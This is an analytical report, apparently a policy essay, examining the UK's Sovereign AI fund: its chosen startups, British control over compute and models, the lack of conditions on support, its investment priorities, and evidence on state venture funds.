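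But the copy will become outdated. Cosine's current model is derived from a Chinese one, Kimi K2.6. IT Brief UK reports that Cosine will not adapt Lumen Sovereign from an existing open-source checkpoint, although the design Cosine has published closely resembles that of Mistral Large 3, a French open-weight model. If developers stopped releasing new open-weight models, Cosine's customers could keep using their existing copies, but Cosine might need far more computing power to build a successor. Cosine's ownership matters for the same reason. A new owner could not access a customer's air-gapped network, but it could stop the updates or raise the price when the contract came up for renewal.

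A computer in Britain can still be under foreign control. Foreign cloud companies own much of the AI computing equipment in the country and manage it through software called a control plane. In the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, Amro Awad warned that servers on British soil "could become unusable" if those companies or their governments restricted access.

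Isambard-AI is much safer from this because the University of Bristol runs it. Nvidia could refuse to sell Britain its next generation of chips, or the US government could forbid the sale, but the processors already in Bristol would probably keep working for years, though the university would gradually run short of spare parts and software updates. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that Doubleword, a British company, already runs models on the machine at a cost 90–95% below that of other leading providers. The size of that saving depends on how the comparison prices the hours Doubleword receives free.

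Later allocations may depend more on American cloud providers. The government is expanding the AI Research Resource under a contract that runs until 2029, and Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* describes the expansion as a brokerage layer over existing clouds, most of them American. A startup that received its hours through one of those clouds would still be exposed to the risk Awad describes. Ineffable has accepted a similar risk by choosing Google Cloud as its preferred supplier.

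### Whether others depend on it

Leverage is the hardest test to pass, and ministers give it the most weight. Kendall said in June that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Britain should become a "keystone" and an "indispensable partner". The House of Lords Library notes that 44 of the 50 promising private AI companies on *Forbes* magazine's April 2026 list were headquartered in the United States. The only British one was Synthesia, which makes video avatars.

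A company gives Britain leverage only if customers have no good substitute and the government can influence what the company supplies. Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, comes close to meeting both conditions. Chipmakers around the world build on its designs, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2022 that Arm had not sold its most powerful server designs to Chinese customers because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences. Both countries had this influence because Arm had engineers there, even though Japan's SoftBank owned the company at the time.

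None of the first eight companies is near Arm's position. Odyssey has more than ten licensees for its latest model, but Nvidia gives away a competing model. Customers of Cosine or Doubleword could switch suppliers with some inconvenience. Ineffable would give Britain enormous leverage if it built the system it describes, but it has nothing yet that anyone could depend on.

### The government's argument

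Ministers have not set out their reasoning in one place, but it is roughly that dependence on foreign AI is risky, and that backing startups early keeps their expertise, decisions and profits in Britain. On this reasoning, the companies the fund has chosen are British in the relevant sense, so backing them makes the country less dependent and gives it more influence.

Sovereign AI seeks a "sovereign edge" in a few fields and rejects a "sovereign wall" around every part of the technology. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found complete self-sufficiency infeasible for almost every country, because AI relies on minerals, energy, chips, data and networks that no country fully controls. The study classes Britain as strong in several areas, including models and governance, but not in computing hardware. Amazon, Google and Microsoft give money to the two think tanks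 that published it, and all three would lose business if governments chose self-sufficiency. Its conclusion is still hard to dispute, since even China and the United States depend on other countries for parts of the supply chain.

Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence" instead, in which a government works out where it depends on others, fixes the weaknesses it can, and spreads its remaining dependence among several suppliers. The fund's "edge" fits this approach but covers only part of it. A country can have world-class drug discovery companies and still rely on one foreign supplier for the software its hospitals use. In May 2026 an MP or peer asked what assessment the government had made of the fund's effect on Britain's reliance on overseas AI infrastructure. Narayan's answer on 8 June described the fund's tools and aims but gave no assessment. The fund was less than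 two months old, so there was little to assess, but he also did not say how the government would assess its effect later.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

By early July 2026, critics had an example of the risk of depending on foreign AI. The US government had placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, and then lifted them. It cited national security, apparently because it feared what the models could do. The House of Lords Library confirms this and says OpenAI faced similar restrictions over GPT-5.6. All the models became available again, reportedly with limits on use to address the security concerns.

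*Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026), an article in the *New Statesman*, said that the controls briefly took Anthropic's most capable models away from users worldwide. Information Matters reported that several independent bodies saw the episode as a precedent. It shows that the American government can cut British users off from a leading model and is willing to do so. But the controls were temporary, and nothing suggests that Washington was trying to put pressure on Britain. They are better evidence of accidental harm from American security policy than of deliberate coercion.

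Critics cite the International Criminal Court as an example of a deliberate cutoff. In 2025 its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy is "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would shut off digital services across Britain or Europe. He may well be right, since doing so would badly damage American companies. But a government can have reason to prepare for a shutdown even if it thinks one unlikely.

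It is less clear that owning shares in startups is the right way to prepare for losing access to American models. A hospital that lost GPT-5.6 today could switch to GLM-5.3, a Chinese company's model that Doubleword offers and that scores nearly as well on the index Doubleword uses. If the hospital ran GLM on its own computers, an American order could not easily take it away. That protection would come from having a copy of the model and the machines to run it, and it would be nearly as good if a French or Japanese company had installed the software.

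A British supplier is more likely to employ people with British security clearance, and a foreign government would have more difficulty ordering it to stop supporting its customers. These advantages matter most in defence and much less to a company that uses AI to summarise invoices.

In the Lords, Baroness Berger and Lord Brennan pressed for Britain to respond to the risk more directly by paying for a national AI model, as several other countries are doing. Lloyd replied that the fund was concentrating on areas where Britain could realistically gain an advantage. That is a sensible way to choose investments, but a country's most dangerous dependencies are often in areas where it has no advantage.

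### Does early backing keep companies in Britain?

The fund's spokesperson, Michael Gaffney, talks of backing founders "to create jobs and economic growth throughout the UK". EMEA Finance reports that fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country and that many founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size. Early funding could change this by letting a company hire its first researchers in Britain, because a team with homes, schools and university ties in London is harder to move than a founder alone.

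DeepMind is evidence that such roots can last. After Google bought it, its London laboratory trained researchers who later founded British companies, including David Silver of Ineffable and Talfan Evans of Cursive. Britain therefore kept much of the expertise after losing ownership, but not most of the profits or the final say over DeepMind's work. This also counts against the government's claim that early backing keeps decisions and value in the country.

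Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer, welcomed the fund's early support in the Lords but said Britain was losing companies to international investors when they scaled up. Lloyd pointed to public computing, procurement and AI growth zones, where the government helps developers build data centres. These could make Britain more attractive, but they do little to match an American investor's offer of several hundred million pounds, and American companies can use some of them too.

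Customers may matter as much as capital. The Bennett School's 2025 Cambridge policy brief, *Navigating AI sovereignty*, warned that support for innovation without demand gives "temporary access to technology rather than lasting capacity". Public bodies buy from large foreign suppliers, British startups struggle to find their first big customers, and overseas businesses use the results of British research. Narayan's letter partly addresses this by promising that the government will be an early customer for some of the startups, and Doubleword's £2 million contract in December was a start. But Lloyd told the Lords that the government does not choose or exclude suppliers purely because of their nationality, so a startup cannot rely on being British to win a sale.

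People can also leave without taking a company with them. Matt Clifford, whose 2025 plan led to the fund, has joined Anthropic. Darling's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) argues that British startups will now compete against someone who was supposed to be their champion. The move is awkward for the government, but one adviser's new job is weak evidence about whether the startups will stay.

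### The freedom-of-information findings

On 7 July 2026 Darling reported that more than one in three of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned, and that the government had attached no conditions to its support. He took this from official responses to freedom of information requests by The New Contract, a group he runs that wants a more ambitious policy on public ownership of technology. Because he has an interest in the result, his interpretation calls for some care, but there is little reason to doubt a count that comes from the government.

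The fund had nine known companies at the time, counting the first eight and Isomorphic Labs, which it backed in May. Three of nine is exactly a third and five is more than half, so "more than one in three" almost certainly means four, or 44%. Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and is very likely one of the four. That would leave three of the first eight, or 37.5%.

Darling's article did not name the four companies. Neither an office in California nor an all-London staff settles whether a company has an American parent, so it would be a mistake to assume that Odyssey and Prima Mente are among the four. "US-owned" could also cover very different arrangements. Alphabet is a giant American corporation with its own plans for AI, while another of the four could be like Harrow, with British founders and a Delaware holding company. The founders' shareholdings would show how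 much control has left the country.

Isomorphic shows that the government doesn't use "British" to mean British-owned. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) listed it among the early-stage British companies in the government's announcement. Ministers can defend the label by pointing to Isomorphic's important research in London. Amanda Brock of Open UK, an industry body for open technology, argues that governments should worry less about where technology comes from and more about making it open. Openness solves part of the problem, because nobody can withdraw a model that customers have already downloaded, but it does not bring Britain the profits or tax revenue that are a large part of Kendall's case for the fund.

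The government's claim that these companies are British in the sense that matters is therefore reasonable if the test is jobs and research, but much weaker if it is who makes the decisions. Kendall invited people to judge the fund by the second test when she promised "greater control" in her launch speech.

### What conditions could achieve

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can review and block takeovers that threaten national security. Darling therefore overstated the problem in writing that the lack of conditions left the state "helpless" to stop companies relocating or selling themselves to a large American firm. In July, for example, an American private equity firm agreed to buy Gooch & Housego, a British maker of optical parts for defence, for £345.6 million. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* explains that the deal needed clearance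 under the Act.

The Act covers only threats to national security, so ministers could not use it simply because a sale would cost Britain jobs or tax revenue. It also applies only to changes in who controls a company or its assets, so a startup that kept the same owners but hired all its new researchers in San Francisco would probably never trigger a review.

The fund could cover those gaps with conditions. It could require a company to keep a certain number of research jobs in Britain, remain resident there for tax, or leave its intellectual property in a British company. Bristows noted in April that other national investment funds often ask for commitments to keep research in the country. Ministers have described lighter obligations. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron asked Lloyd to rule out support for companies that train models abroad on copyrighted work without a licence. Lloyd replied only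 that companies must comply with applicable UK law, including copyright law when they use the computing time. A British company could therefore, in principle, train a model abroad under looser rules and still qualify.

The best argument against strict conditions is that they would drive away the strongest founders. Suppose a founder can take £5 million from the fund, with a ten-year ban on moving the company's headquarters, or £5 million from a private investor with no ban. If the company is in demand, the founder will probably choose the private money, because the ban might put off a future investor or buyer. A weaker company with no other offer would accept the fund's terms. The fund would end up backing companies that stayed in Britain but that no other investor wanted, which would give Britain neither a good return nor much leverage.

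The fund therefore relies mostly on incentives. It pays the legal fees of startups that "flip" to a British parent, which would bring the parent under UK company law and give British courts more say in shareholder disputes. But the same shareholders would still own the company. If the other three US-owned companies are startups with American holding companies, flips could reduce Darling's count to Isomorphic alone without increasing British ownership of any of them. A flip can also lead to a large tax bill, which Kendall did not offer to pay.

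The fund's rights of first refusal help it keep a stake as companies grow, but they don't let it stop a company from moving or being sold. Its shareholdings are also likely to be too small to block either by voting. Its stake in Ineffable, for example, is probably well under 1%.

The argument about driving founders away is much weaker for free computing time. The fund values an average award at about £2.3 million, and private investors rarely give away anything comparable. The fund could ask a company to repay the value of its hours if it moved most of its research abroad within five years. A founder who planned to stay would have little reason to refuse. Taxpayers would get their money back if the company left, although the repayment would be too small to stop a company determined to go, since £2.3 million is about 0.2% of Odyssey's $1.45 billion valuation.

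## What the choices show about the fund's priorities

In its May 2026 strategy statement, Sovereign AI named five areas where it would concentrate its investments. The fund's home page now lists them as compute and infrastructure; foundation models; health and life sciences; scientific discovery; and trust, safety and assurance. The fund published the statement after choosing its first eight companies, but probably did not write the list to fit them, because it names much the same areas for use of its supercomputer time, plus technology with both civilian and military uses.

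### Where the first eight fit

The table places each company by its main product.

| Area | What it covers | First eight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | AI chips, and software that gets more out of them | Callosum, Doubleword |
| Foundation models | New model designs and training methods | Cosine, Odyssey, Cursive, Ineffable |
| Health and life sciences | Drug discovery and other medical uses | Prima Mente |
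| Scientific discovery | Designing materials and proteins, and automating experiments | Twig Bio |
| Trust, safety and assurance | Testing and monitoring AI systems | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. Cosine fits the civilian and military category better than any of the five areas, and Ineffable hopes to make scientific discoveries. But almost any sorting would put more companies in foundation models than in any other area, and six of the eight companies, including Prima Mente and Twig, train their own large models.

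The type of support on offer partly explains this. Six of the companies came through the call for supercomputer time. That call required applicants to have a material need for computing, which favoured companies that train large models. A company that designs chips mostly needs engineers and money for manufacturing, and one that audits other people's models may need little computing power.

None of the first eight companies made chips. The fund describes its compute area as including specialised chips and photonics, which uses light to move or process data, but it chose only software companies in that area.

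The fund also did not choose any company mainly for its work on safety or assurance. Doubleword comes closest, because its software lets customers audit the models they run, but it mostly sells cheaper inference. Sovereign AI argues on its home page that Britain does not need to build every model and can instead "define the conditions under which models are trusted". Startups already work on this, including Mindgard, which grew out of Lancaster University and tests AI systems for security flaws.

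The lack of an assurance company among the eight is weak evidence that the fund neglects that area. If each company were equally likely to come from any of the five areas, there would be a 68% chance that at least one area had none. Britain also has far more startups that build or use models than startups that test them, so the lack of an assurance company is even less surprising.

The government also pays for safety work in other ways. Ingham (2026) reported in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that the October package included £120 million for the AI Security Institute. One of the first four competitions in the government's AI procurement scheme is for ways to manage the risks of AI agents. The gap is therefore in the fund's portfolio, not in government policy as a whole.

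### London and DeepMind

At least seven of the first eight companies have their headquarters or an office in London. This is partly to be expected, because London companies usually attract well over half of British venture capital. But it fits poorly with the government's statement, in the Cabinet Office announcement about the chip designer OLIX, that the fund's companies create well-paid jobs "right across the country". The fund later backed companies in Cambridge and Bristol, which are also in the south of England.

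Former DeepMind staff are less dominant among the founders than the publicity about Ineffable might suggest. David Silver of Ineffable and Talfan Evans of Cursive worked at DeepMind, but Callosum's founders came from neuroscience at Cambridge, and Odyssey's from self-driving cars. Odyssey co-founder Jeff Hawke used to work at Wayve, which hosted the fund's launch.

The fund's equity investments have stronger ties to DeepMind than its awards of computing time, which went to a more varied group. Two of its first three equity investments were in companies led by some of DeepMind's best-known people, one by Silver and the other by co-founder Demis Hassabis.

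### Three explanations for the choices

The fund says it backs fields where Britain is strong and where government support could be decisive. It may instead have followed well-known founders and the private investors already backing them, or chosen whichever startups were ready, since it had only a few weeks to assemble a list for the launch. These three explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

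| Explanation | Prediction for the first eight | Prediction for later choices |
|---|---|---|
| British strengths | Companies in fields where Britain leads, including AI safety | The same fields, even when the founders are unknown |
| Founders and investors | Famous founders, or companies that leading investors already back | Large rounds led by private investors, in whichever fields are attracting money |
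| Readiness | Companies whose projects could start at once | A different mix, including fields where deals take longer |

The first eight startups alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Ineffable fits the second explanation well, but most of the compute recipients had no famous founder. The short application period for computing time fits the third. The fund's later choices are a better test, because it had more time to make them and a larger team.

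### The companies added since April

By early December 2026 the fund had backed at least 16 companies, ten of them with equity. It had announced eight since April.

Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug design company, came first, in May. It uses the technology behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. CuspAI, based in Cambridge, followed in July. It uses AI to search for new materials, such as ones that could capture carbon dioxide.

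In August the fund announced OLIX, its fifth equity investment and eleventh company overall. OLIX is designing a family of inference chips, each specialised for one part of a model's work. OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in the year, and the fund joined a further round of at least $100 million.

Augur, whose backing was announced on 14 October, received an equity investment and time on Isambard-AI, according to Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026). Its software looks for unusual behaviour and follows incidents across many cameras and other sensors, according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur*. Augur sells the software for protecting public spaces and critical infrastructure.

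The fund announced or joined four more deals in November. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) describes Potential Sciences, which uses the laws of physics to calculate how chemicals behave, so that AI models for designing medicines can rely less on slow laboratory experiments. The company, too, received equity investment and computing time.

Tendrils Compute, a team of four in Cambridge, is redesigning the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that AI agents use to run programs and other tools. The company had no chip when it raised its seed round. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026), the American venture firm Benchmark led the $30 million round, and the fund was one of eight co-investors.

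Fractile, which works in London and Bristol, plans to speed up inference by stacking memory directly on top of the processor. The fund and the British Business Bank joined a $720 million round on 11 November that valued the company at over £5 billion.

The last was Agon, on 23 November. The company is building a "virtual battlefield" for training and testing military AI systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). The fund invested in a $70 million round alongside a second state fund, which specialises in national security.

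| Area | First eight | Added later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Foundation models | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Health and life sciences | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Scientific discovery | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Trust, safety and assurance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security and defence, outside the five areas | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At the Budget on 28 October, the government added a sixth area, physical and industrial AI, which covers robots and AI in factories, energy and transport. It also announced £140 million more for the fund, according to the Cabinet Office. That would take the total to £640 million and explain the "£600M+" on the fund's home page. The £140 million probably includes the £60 million for direct investment that the Treasury had announced a few days earlier, though this isn't stated in either announcement.

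### How the explanations hold up

Readiness explains fairly well why the fund backed no chip companies in April. Three of the eight later companies design processors, and deals with such companies are large and slow to arrange. But government policy also changed in June, when ministers published the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which claimed "real strengths" for Britain in the field. The fund announced its support for OLIX less than two months later. It may have wanted chip companies all along, or it may have responded to the plan.

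Policy has since moved further in the same direction. On 6 December the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million to buy hardware from Fractile, OLIX and a third British company, Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The state is now both a shareholder in, and a customer of, two of the three companies. Its orders should make their shares more valuable, so a good return on those shares would be weaker evidence that the fund had chosen well.

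Seven months was long enough to find an assurance company if the fund had wanted one, so readiness does not explain the gap in safety. Fourteen of the 16 companies fit one of the original five areas. If each of those 14 were equally likely to come from any area, the chance of at least one empty area would be about 21%, down from 68% for the first eight. This suggests that the gap is not due to chance, but it is far from conclusive. Agon partly fills the gap because it tests whether military AI works as intended, but it also trains the systems and sells only to defence. A company that tested AI for banks or hospitals would be closer to what the fund describes.

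The same gap counts against the idea that the fund simply follows British strengths. AI safety is one of Britain's clearest advantages, and the fund itself describes the country's safety research base as "globally leading". The idea is otherwise hard to test, and does little to explain why the fund chose one field over another, because the fund claims a British advantage in every area on its list. These claims include depth in chip design, a world-leading concentration of machine learning researchers and unmatched health data. When ministers added physical AI, the fund's website credited Britain with "world-leading robotics research".

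The equity investments fit the second explanation best. Six of the ten companies have raised at least $100 million in a single round: Callosum, Ineffable, Isomorphic, CuspAI, OLIX and Fractile. Tech.eu's funding database lists Jeff Bezos, Kleiner Perkins, Temasek and Thrive Capital among the fund's co-investors. In *Tendrils Compute raises $30M to “redo the CPU”*, Tech.eu described Tendrils as one of several British chip startups that investors were backing, so private money was already going into the field.

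The size of the rounds is better evidence of the fund's priorities than the presence of private investors, which the fund's own rules call for. The fund said in its strategy statement that it usually invests early, where its support can have an "outsized impact", but Fractile was on its third major round.

The fund gives less weight to a founder's fame than to the approval of other investors. Sovereign AI (2026) called both Hassabis and Silver "one of the defining figures in modern AI". But James Dacombe of OLIX was 25 when he raised $220 million, and few people outside the industry had heard of him. Joséphine Kant of Sovereign AI said that after their first meeting she was convinced he would be "one of the most important founders of his generation".

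Venture investors often talk this way, and the fund hired its leaders from venture capital. Kant had worked at Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and advises very young startups, according to *The UK Launches Its $675 Million Sovereign AI Fund*. Sovereign AI (2026) describes the managing partner's job as "identifying high-potential founders". A team with this background will probably choose people and deals first, then check that they fit a priority area. The priority areas can limit the fund's choices only loosely. The fund backed Augur two weeks before the Budget added a sixth area, and Augur's camera software is an imperfect match even for that one.

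### What additionality means

Additionality is the difference public support makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a startup raises £10 million, including £2 million from the fund. If private investors would have supplied the whole £10 million anyway, the fund has added nothing to the round. If they would have supplied only £8 million, it has added £2 million. If they would have supplied only £5 million, but the fund's involvement reassured them enough to supply £8 million, it has added £5 million. Economists call attracting the extra £3 million of private money "crowding in".

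The fund can affect more than how much money a company raises. Without it, Saltmarsh might have raised the same £10 million but moved to California, so the fund would have kept a company in Britain. Saltmarsh might also have done the same work in the same place a year later, and then the fund's effect would have been to speed it up. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the fund, so they estimate it, usually by comparing companies that received support with similar ones that did not.

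The fund may earn an excellent return on a company that every investor wants to back, but its investment has little additionality because the company could have raised the money elsewhere. The fund's money matters most to companies that no private investor will back, though these are more likely to fail. A state fund is best suited to good companies that private investors underrate, or that bring benefits those investors cannot profit from.

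Waiting for private investors' approval can make a stake more expensive. Fractile's reported valuation rose from about $1 billion in May to $7 billion in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026), although the company had not yet produced a commercial chip. £10 million would have bought about 1.3% of the company in May and about 0.2% in November. Investing in May would have been riskier, but a state fund exists to take that kind of risk.

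The government did not disclose what the fund paid. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* repeated a report in *The Telegraph* that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds". If that were true, one deal would have used a large part of the fund's budget, and the fund might well have made a real difference to the round. The figure was more likely the size of the whole round than the fund's contribution.

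### Where support was likeliest to matter

Of the first eight startups, Ineffable probably needed the fund's money least. The fund's share of the $1.1 billion round was very small, and leading American investors wanted to take part. Silver already lived and worked in London, though the investment might still have strengthened his ties to Britain. His company could have paid for its own visas.

Callosum is a better candidate. It had raised only $10.25 million by February 2026, so a £10 million investment that spring would have more than doubled its funding. But the fund's money may not have arrived until the $100 million round in August, when £10 million would have been about 13% of the total. In that case, the fund's main contribution before August was its public promise to invest, which may have made other investors more confident. Whether it did depends on when Atomico, the European venture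 firm that led the August round, decided to invest, which neither company has disclosed.

The strongest case is for computing time, at least for the companies that were short of it. Cosine probably was, since it announced a seed round of only $2.5 million in 2024. It may have raised more since, but an award worth about £2.3 million was large for a company of that size, and Cosine is using it to train a model it might otherwise have had to postpone. Cursive may also have been short of computing time, since it has about 15 staff and its plan depends on expensive training.

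The argument is weaker for the other four. Odyssey and Prima Mente already had large commercial clusters, and neither Twig nor Doubleword has shown a clear need. Any gain for the companies also has to be weighed against the research academics could have done with the same hours.

A 2017 study from the United States supports the idea that modest early help can matter more than large sums later. The economist Sabrina Howell compared companies that narrowly won research grants from the US Department of Energy with companies that narrowly missed them. An early grant of up to $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, and the effect was stronger for companies short of money. Larger grants at the next stage made little difference. These were cash grants to energy and technology companies, so the result may not fully apply to GPU hours.

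Sovereign AI could run a similar comparison. It assessed the applicants for computing time against four tests, so it should know which companies only just missed out. It could follow the narrow winners and losers for five years and compare how much money they raised, how many people they employed in Britain and whether they stayed. With only six winners in the first round, the results would be very uncertain, but they would become more useful as the fund made more awards.

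### The case for state venture funds

Economists who favour state investment usually begin with spillovers, the benefits of a company's work that its owners cannot charge for. An engineer who learns chip design at a startup may later use the skill at another company, which benefits without paying the startup. Investors ignore such benefits when they decide what to fund, so they tend to invest less than would be best for the country.

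A British example is Inmos, a computer chip company that the National Enterprise Board, a state holding company, set up in 1978 with its British base in Bristol. The government sold its stake in 1984, and Inmos later passed into foreign ownership. But former employees went on to start other chip companies in the city. David May, who designed Inmos's best-known processor, co-founded XMOS, and Simon Knowles co-founded Graphcore. Fractile and OLIX now have offices in Bristol. Inmos was a disappointment as a national champion, but it left behind skills that were not reflected in the sale price of the government's shares. It is only one case, and other state investments of the period left much less.

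Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* that governments have often paid for the riskiest early work behind successful technologies, including the internet, and have left most of the profit to private investors. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing on the fund by the law firm Travers Smith, suggests that her work influenced Labour's policy.

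One of her examples is a pair of US government loans, about $465 million to the electric car maker Tesla and $535 million to the solar panel maker Solyndra. Solyndra went bankrupt and taxpayers lost most of the money. Tesla repaid its loan with interest, but the government owned no shares when the company's value soared. Shares in Tesla could have covered the loss on Solyndra many times over. Investors sometimes make a similar complaint. In City AM's *Autumn Budget*, Alessandro Maiano, co-founder of the technology investor Wilbe, pointed out that taxpayers fund the riskiest stages.

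This argument supports Sovereign AI's equity investments better than its free computing time. It also works only if the fund's stakes are large enough, because the profit from owning 0.25% of a hugely successful company may not cover many failures.

### The case against, and the British evidence

Critics doubt that officials can choose companies better than investors who risk their own money. Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School reviewed many government programmes in *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009) and found that they often failed through poor design. In some, officials spread money around for political reasons, and in others they ignored what private investors knew. He recommended that governments require private investors to put in money too, as Sovereign AI does. This requirement protects the fund from backing companies that nobody else believes in, but it also steers it towards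 companies that could have raised the money elsewhere.

State funds can also push private investors out. A fund that doesn't need a full commercial return can pay more for shares, and private funds that can't match its prices will do fewer deals. In a 2006 study, Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh found that tax-subsidised venture funds in Canada had displaced so much private money that the total supply of venture capital may have fallen. Sovereign AI is less likely to have this effect, because it promises to invest on market terms and usually takes a small part of each round.

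International evidence is more favourable to funds that invest alongside private ones. James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann (2015) found that companies with both state and private venture capital raised more money than those with private capital alone, and were more likely to be listed on a stock exchange or sold. Companies with only state venture capital raised much less. The study cannot fully rule out that state funds joined companies that were already stronger, and Sovereign AI may have done the same.

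The closest British evidence comes from earlier schemes that combined public and private money. In a 2009 report for the innovation foundation Nesta and the British Venture Capital Association, Paul Nightingale and colleagues compared 782 companies that such schemes had backed since 1995 with similar companies they had not backed. They found that the backing helped only modestly. The researchers thought that many of the funds were too small to support companies through later rounds, and that rules tying some funds to one region had limited their choice of companies.

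Sovereign AI avoids some of these weaknesses. It can invest anywhere in the country, and £500 million is far more than most of the earlier funds had. But its normal limit of £10 million per investment gives it little influence over a company that raises hundreds of millions, so part of the old problem remains. Sovereign AI also chooses companies itself, while the earlier schemes mostly left that to private managers.

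The government still uses private managers elsewhere. Sifted reported that the British Business Bank would put up to £150 million into a fund for British AI hardware companies run by Playground Global, an American venture firm whose partners include Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive. A private manager faces less political pressure and, in this case, knows far more about chips than most officials. But it charges fees and keeps part of the profit, and it has less reason to care whether a company stays in Britain. Over the next few years the two funds will invest in the same small group of British chip companies, which should make the two approaches easier to compare.
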